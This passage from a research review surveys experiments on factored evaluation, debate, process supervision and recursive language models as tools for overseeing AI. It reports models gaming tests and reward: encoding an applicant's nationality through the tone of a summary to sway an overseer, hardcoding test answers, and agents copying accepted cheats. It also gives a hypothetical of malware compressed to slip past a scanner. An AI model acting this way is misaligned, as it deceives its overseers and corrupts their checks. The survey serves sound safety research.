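Ought never reported that experiment. *Automating reasoning about the future at Ought* states that Ought ended its factored evaluation experiments at the end of 2019 and then built Elicit, a tool for forecasters. In October 2020, Ought's *Judgmental forecasting today* still listed factored evaluation among the "yet unproven" approaches that might let machines exceed human reasoning. It also described human work as too expensive to supply good reasoning on a large scale. Ought's *Updates* lists no later experiment in which people judged arguments in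 pieces. Elicit became a research assistant for finding and summarising academic papers, and later an independent company.

Wei Dai later asked under Evans's post whether this had been the last report, since the results seemed inconclusive and Ought had talked about doing more. He got no reply there. In August 2022, someone asked Ought's staff in *AMA Ought* whether anyone was still researching factored cognition. One answered that, apart from the work on Elicit, they weren't sure. Another named a few interested researchers, including Sam Bowman at New York University.

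Bowman's group did run experiments on human judges, but with a different design. For *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues hired 14 writers to argue for right and wrong answers to questions about long stories, with supporting quotations. The judges had 90 seconds with the story, far too little time to read it. They did best when they had the quotations without the arguments. The researchers suspected that the arguments might have helped if the writers could have responded to each other.

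Michael, Mahdi and colleagues let them do so in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023). Of the later experiments, theirs was the closest to Ought's game. Two people who had read a story argued for different answers to a question about it, one of which was wrong, before a judge who could see only their arguments and verified quotations. Most participants were undergraduates from the university's debating team.

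The judges chose correctly in 84% of 154 debates. They were right in 74% of 96 sessions with a single expert, who argued for the wrong answer half the time. The debates revealed only 3.5% of the story on average, so the judges had not read enough to answer for themselves. But in 46% of the debates that judges got wrong, the honest debater had failed to use important evidence well, a problem Ought had also seen in its rebuttals.

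These results support having an opponent who can reply. They don't test factored evaluation, because one judge read the whole debate and passed no subquestions to other judges. *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* describes a research plan in which the debaters work out their own way of arguing and one judge again evaluates the entire argument. No later experiment with people seems to have repeated Ought's design, in which each judge sees one step and a rule combines their verdicts.

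A study with language models as judges divided the judging in a different way. Akinwande, Kolter and Nayebi (2026), in *Sharding Prevents LLM Oversight Failures and Adversarial Exploitation*, had a model check an attempt to replicate a research paper against 116 criteria. They measured its agreement with expert graders on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A single run that checked all the criteria scored 0.60, and a larger computing budget did not help. Dividing the criteria among separate runs raised the score to 0.79.

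In a comparison of group sizes, runs that each checked 32 criteria scored higher (0.86) than runs that each checked only one (0.73). Every run could read the whole submission, so the researchers had divided the list of questions but not the evidence. A judge who can read everything can look up the context that would have shown Ought's participants that the "rich kids" were adults.

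## Experiments with language models as the helpers

Ought used volunteers because in 2018 no language model could do their work. Models can now split questions, answer small parts of them and judge the answers, so tree size is much less of an obstacle. The seven Mosaic sessions allowed at most 2,000 short turns, while one experiment in 2025 used more than three million model calls.

Dividing the work may produce better answers, which researchers can test by scoring them. It may also give an overseer better reasons to trust the answers. Testing the second effect requires some wrong answers, preferably ones that could mislead the overseer. Most experiments with language models have tested only whether the answers improve.

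### Early systems, 2019 to 2023

In 2019 Ought tried to automate splitting questions with GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. One system handled questions such as which of the schools Ernest Rutherford attended was founded last. It split each question, sent the parts to Google and combined the results, and it answered about 30% of a set called Complex Web Questions. Another model learned from human examples how to split numerical estimates. For example, to estimate the number of cells in a tiny frog, it should ask for the volumes of the frog and of one cell, then divide. Its steps matched the human ones 15% of the time, though a step can be sensible without matching. Ought called both results weak evidence.

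The research group EleutherAI gave GPT-3, the next model in the series, nested sums such as (9 × 2 + 7) × 1 − 1. On the simplest sums, GPT-3 was right 66% of the time when it wrote out each step and 15% when it answered at once. When EleutherAI padded the direct version with spaces to give GPT-3 as much computation as in the stepwise version, the model scored 14%, so the benefit came from the written steps. With three levels of nesting, the stepwise score fell to 17%.

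In a second test, GPT-3 evaluated functions by splitting each one into calls to simpler functions. It got 22% right with one level of splitting and less than 1% with three. The worked examples in the published prompt contain mistakes, such as giving *f*(5) as 5 when the formula gives 44, which may have lowered these scores. On multiple-choice word problems with five options, GPT-3 scored between 21% and 22%, barely better than guessing, whether or not it saw worked solutions. EleutherAI suspected that GPT-3 had trouble deciding what to calculate, which the solutions mostly left unexplained.

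In 2021, OpenAI researchers, including Christiano, used decomposition to summarise whole books. A version of GPT-3 summarised short passages, then summarised groups of those summaries, and continued until one summary covered the book. People trained it by writing and comparing summaries of single pieces, so they didn't have to read the book first. For about 5% of books, the model's summaries were as good as human-written ones. The method was close to amplified oversight, since people used the model's lower-level summaries to judge its higher-level ones. But a detail missing from a low-level summary was also missing from the summaries built from it.

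In 2023 Ought described iterated decomposition, in which a developer reads through a failed run, finds the step that went wrong and improves it, often by splitting it further. Accuracy rose from 25% to 65% on identifying the placebo used in a medical trial, and from 38% to 69% on questions about language-processing papers. The written steps helped people find mistakes, though the developers already knew which final answers were wrong.

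### Whether the written steps explain the answer

A model's written reasoning is useful to an overseer only if the answer depends on it, a property researchers call faithfulness. *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) tested whether splitting a question into subquestions makes the reasoning more faithful.

One of their examples asks whether Scooby-Doo, a cartoon Great Dane, could fit in a kangaroo's pouch. With chain of thought, the usual method, the model writes its reasoning in one continuous passage before answering. With factored decomposition, one copy of the model is asked only how big a Great Dane is, and another only how big a kangaroo's pouch is. The model then uses their answers to decide. In an intermediate version, the model writes the same kind of subquestions but answers them all in one context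 that includes the original question.

The researchers used 1,200 multiple-choice questions and a model from the Claude 1.3 family. They measured how often the final answer changed when they added mistakes to the reasoning, and how much accuracy changed when the prompt contained something misleading, such as a user suggesting the wrong answer.

| Method | Accuracy | Answers that changed after mistakes were added | Effect of a misleading prompt on accuracy |
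|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 86.0% | 9.6% | −11.3 points |
| Subquestions in one context | 85.6% | 28.7% | −16.0 points |
| Subquestions in separate contexts | 81.8% | 33.6% | −3.6 points |

Answering each subquestion in a separate context made the model much harder to mislead, because a copy given only a question about kangaroos has no information about which answer the user prefers. Subquestions alone did not protect the model, which did worse with a misleading prompt when it answered them all in one context.

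Isolation lowered accuracy by about four points compared with chain of thought. The model scored 79.7% when it saw a few examples and answered immediately, so factored decomposition kept only a third of chain of thought's improvement over that score. This fits Wei Dai's prediction that people and models lose something when they can't see the whole question.

The second column of figures also points to a risk. An answer that follows the written steps also follows any mistakes in them, so a bad helper can do more damage. An overseer who reads the steps has a better chance of catching a mistake, but still has to know or find out the relevant facts, such as the size of a kangaroo's pouch.

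### From amplification to "supervise process"

By 2022 language models were good enough for Ought to build products with them, and it had a new name for the approach, supervising process. Ought's *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* places machine-learning systems on a spectrum. At one end are systems that divide a task in ways people understand, with people supervising each reasoning step. At the other are systems that developers train as a whole and judge by their final results.

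Ought argued that, in the short term, supervising the process makes machine learning useful where nobody can measure results soon enough, as in long-range forecasting, policy and theoretical research. It also argued that, in the long term, powerful systems trained on results may learn to game the measurements. Ought built its research assistant, Elicit, on the principle of supervising the process.

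Many systems would fall in between. Ought imagined a business adviser that imitates decisions people judge to be good before seeing the results. When several options look about equally good, it chooses among them using an opaque model's prediction of long-term returns. People would limit what the adviser could recommend, but the final choice would still depend on measured returns.

Other writers adopted the phrase. *Thoughts on process-based supervision* reports that Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, cited Ought's essay and said he got the idea mainly from Christiano. In January 2025 its author added a note that the idea was now also called MONA.

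Ought's definition combines approval-direction with amplification, but a developer can use the first without the second, and MONA does.

### Approving single steps

In the MONA experiments described earlier, Farquhar and colleagues used the same feedback for ordinary reinforcement learning and their own method. The methods differed only in whether a reward at the end of the task also trained the model's earlier steps. Nobody divided the judgment of a step into subquestions.

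The loan experiment gives the clearest evidence. The applicant's finances pointed to the right decision only 70% of the time, so a model could do much better by using nationality. To find out whether it did, the researchers changed only the nationality in each application. The model with ordinary training then did much worse, while the MONA model was unaffected.

One applicant was a teacher who earned $61,468 a year and spent $61,113. When the application described her as Welsh, the model with ordinary training wrote a favourable summary that called her debt-to-income ratio very low. When it described her as English, the summary warned that she had very little disposable income. The model could then base its decision on the summary's tone, and an overseer who read either summary alone would probably not notice.

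A mistake in the experiment suggests that the overseer's judgment had little to do with the result. In one run, the researchers accidentally rewarded the model for mentioning nationality instead of penalising it. Ordinary training still produced a model that conveyed nationality through tone without mentioning it, probably because the model was already reluctant to mention it. The benefit of MONA seems to have come from not using the final reward to train the first step.

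MONA therefore provides evidence about trust, since it removed a reason to deceive the overseer, but not about decomposition. It also doesn't help the overseer judge steps that are too large to evaluate accurately, which is the problem amplification was supposed to solve. In the programming experiment, a model could cheat in one step by writing code that recognised each expected test and printed the right answer. Farquhar and colleagues advise designers to make each step no larger than the overseer can judge accurately. The two methods could work together if amplification allowed an overseer to judge larger steps, but the researchers did not test the combination.

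They also advised against using MONA on the systems of early 2025, for which they thought better monitoring would be enough. They were concerned about much more capable agents. For example, an agent that earns money by sending malicious software might set off a scanner, and ordinary training against that scanner could teach the agent to compress the software until the scanner missed it.

### Models that call themselves

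A language model can read only a limited amount of text at once, and its answers often get worse well before it reaches the limit. Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025), in *Recursive Language Models*, avoided the problem by storing the text in a separate program. The model starts with little more than the text's length and its first few words. It then writes code to search the text, cut it into pieces and call a model on each piece. Similarly, a copy in Christiano's meta-execution could pass on a pointer to a long list without reading the list.

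In the main experiment, GPT-5 directed the work and a smaller model, GPT-5-mini, handled the pieces. The scores below are out of 100.

| Task | GPT-5 alone | Code but no helpers | One level of helpers | Up to three levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a large body of software | 24.0 | 58.0 | 62.0 | 58.0 |
| Research questions on 1,000 documents | 0.0 | 88.0 | 91.3 | 92.0 |
| Labelling and counting entries in a long list | 44.0 | 36.0 | 56.0 | 58.0 |
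| Finding pairs of entries that fit a description | 0.1 | 43.9 | 58.0 | 76.0 |

Nearly all of the improvement on the 1,000 documents, which were far too long for GPT-5 to read, came from writing code to search them. Helpers mattered more for the two list tasks, where the answer depended on nearly every entry and a keyword search wasn't enough. The pairs task had only 20 questions and the counting task 50, so differences of a few points mean little.

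The extra calls did not make the method impractically expensive. With one level of helpers, a question about the documents cost $0.99 on average, less than the researchers estimated it would cost to have GPT-5-mini read them all once. Stuhlmüller had worried that dividing a problem might take exponentially more work than solving it normally, but here the model could choose which parts of the text to read, so it never had to run a full tree.

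More levels of helpers did not always improve results. Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder model scored 66 on the software questions with no helpers, 56 with one level and 44 with up to three. It often made syntax errors, and when its helpers could also call helpers, they made the same errors.

Zhang and colleagues also tried a newer model, GPT-5.2, on reasoning problems made up of many linked parts. Overall, it scored 38.7% alone and 50.6% when it could divide the problems, but its score fell from 26.0% to 5.6% in mathematics and from 40.4% to 11.0% in computer science. With hints on how to divide the problems, it scored 32.0% in mathematics, 46.0% in computer science and 65.6% overall. In iterated amplification, H has to choose good subquestions, and poor ones can evidently be worse than not splitting the problem.

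The skill can be learned to some extent. The researchers trained a small model on 1,000 examples of a larger model dividing problems, and the small model's scores on the four tasks in the table rose by a median of 28%, although the examples came from other tasks. This resembles the training of H′, the 2018 model that learned to ask H's questions. Distillation in Christiano's sense would instead train the model to answer without dividing the problem.

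*Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (2026) proves a theorem about how much this kind of recursion could achieve. In its setup, a model can call a copy of itself on a subtask and receive only the copy's answer. If each copy has room for an amount of text S, the system can solve problems whose computation takes time exponential in S, while a model working in a single context would need room for an exponentially long text. The theorem assumes that the system has the right instructions. Stuhlmüller made a similar point when he said that people working in short sessions could run any program, though in both cases somebody still has to find the program.

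Keeping only the answer from each finished call saves space but makes oversight harder. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) describes the calls as a stack. A new call goes on top, and when it finishes, the program removes it and passes its answer to the call below. Suppose a helper reports that a rail line would cost $50 million a year to maintain. The copy that asked never receives the reasoning behind the figure, so it has the same problem as H in the 2018 method. A developer could save every call for people to read, but the readers would have to know which ones to check.

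None of these tests included a helper trying to mislead the model that called it. Zhang and colleagues write that researchers have hardly begun to study safeguards for such systems. The results are good evidence that models can successfully divide some kinds of work, which Ought's volunteers struggled to do, but they don't show that an overseer can rely on the answers.

### A million small steps

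Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, divided a task about as finely as possible. They used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, using a third peg for extra space and never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 2²⁰ − 1, or 1,048,575, moves. In earlier tests, leading models that wrote out the whole solution had rarely solved the puzzle with more than five or six disks.

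The researchers used a separate call to GPT-4.1-mini, a small model, for every move. Each call received the strategy, the disk positions and the previous move, and returned the next move and the new positions. The program repeated the call until one answer was three votes ahead of any other. The system made all 1,048,575 moves without a mistake.

If each call is right with probability *p*, and the wrong answers all agree with one another, the right answer wins the vote with probability

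1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*) / *p*)^*k*),

where *k* is the required lead. Suppose each call is wrong 1% of the time. With a lead of three, the system would complete the whole puzzle about 34% of the time, and with a lead of four, about 99%. The actual error rate was lower, so a lead of three was enough. The lead has to grow only with the logarithm of the number of steps, which keeps the cost manageable for very long tasks.

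This supports Christiano's 2016 proposal that voting could stop failures from building up. It also suggests a way to use larger trees for judging arguments. With the same voting rule and independent errors, judges who accept each sound step 99% of the time would accept a sound depth-5 tree more than 99.9% of the time, compared with about 30% without voting.

But Ought's film-review judges tended to believe the same false steps, so their errors were not independent. Meyerson and colleagues explicitly require that no wrong answer be more likely than the right one.

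Some errors were correlated even in this simple puzzle. If they had been independent, the first two votes should both have been wrong on no more than one or two of the million moves. The researchers found more such cases, and one move took 18 rounds of voting. They reduced the number of these cases by discarding answers that were unusually long or badly formatted, which tended to appear when the model's reasoning had gone wrong.

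The puzzle also avoids two of the difficulties with voting that Christiano had listed, because the researchers supplied a plan that allowed only one correct move at each point. They also chose the size of the steps. With the puzzle, they deliberately tested only the models' ability to carry out a plan, not their ability to think of one. In a smaller experiment, they had models split long multiplications themselves, voting on how to do it, and called the results promising.

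Meyerson and colleagues argue, without testing it, that dividing work into very small steps would make AI safer, because each model call receives little information, can affect little and is easy to check. A model shown only three pegs has little opportunity to deceive anyone. But a helper with so little information can't tell whether it is contributing to something harmful, so its good intentions provide no protection. Yudkowsky made this objection in 2018, using the Chinese room.

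### When helpers can see one another's work

Many systems let AI agents read what their teammates have done. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied whether this spreads cheating. Vaid ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents, giving them programming problems with one faulty test that correct code would fail. An agent could submit correct code anyway, report the faulty test, or cheat by writing code to pass it, which the instructions forbade.

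Agents based on GPT-5.6 Luna, the OpenAI model used in most of the experiments, cheated 7% of the time when they worked alone. In teams, they could read a record of earlier submissions. Among agents that saw that the system had accepted a teammate's cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. The other OpenAI models and two open models also cheated more after seeing an accepted cheat. Claude Opus 5.5 did not, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

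One experiment added an AI reviewer, which read the code and decided whether to accept it. The reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats. But the rejected code stayed in the record, where agents could see how the cheat worked, and 59 of the 172 agents who saw it went on to cheat. Some of them might have cheated anyway, since in an earlier experiment a third of agents cheated with an empty record when told that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Even so, in other experiments that changed only the label on a cheat, most agents copied it when it was marked as rejected.

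Christiano had expected copies of himself to correct one another's mistakes, and Vaid's agents sometimes did. When one agent cheated and nobody objected, 61 of 80 others cheated too. After one honest agent posted a warning, 12 cheated, and after two warnings, only two did. But if the system had already accepted the cheat, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning. Mistakenly approving one bad answer can therefore lead to more, because the other helpers learn what the overseer will accept.

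Amplification partly protects against this because each helper normally starts with only its own question. In Vaid's experiments, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of agents whose first problem had an empty record. The rate was 39% when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes. Separate contexts also made the model harder to mislead in the Anthropic experiment, so isolation seems to help oversight even where it lowers accuracy.

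Even if no helper sees another's work, a cheat that the overseer accepts could spread through training, because in iterated amplification the next model learns from accepted answers. How much this would matter is untested, since Vaid's models did not learn between tasks and the experiments covered only programming.

### Models judging research proposals

Vaid's reviewer had to check code against a clear rule. Amplified approval is meant for harder judgments, such as whether a research project is worth doing. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested models on this kind of judgment, using AI safety research proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6.

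Experienced researchers scored the proposals from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept only judgments in which the researchers had strong confidence, which left 92 pairs of proposals, each with a preferred proposal. They estimated that human researchers would agree with these preferences 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Because there were only 92 pairs, the model's true rate could plausibly be from about 50% to 70%.

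Fable 5 would be a poor source of approval. If a developer trained a model on its choices, about four in ten rewards would go to the proposal the experts liked less. The model could also learn to make the kinds of proposals that Fable 5 overrates, as in the failure of the oversight lemma.

TASTE does not test whether subquestions would help. Akinwande and colleagues improved a model's judgments by dividing up a list of criteria, but they already had the list. For a research proposal, someone would first have to decide which questions matter, such as whether the experiment could give a clear answer and whether anyone has already done it. A direct test would give two groups of copies the same 92 pairs and the same amount of computation. One group would judge each pair as a whole, and the other would divide the judgment into subquestions.
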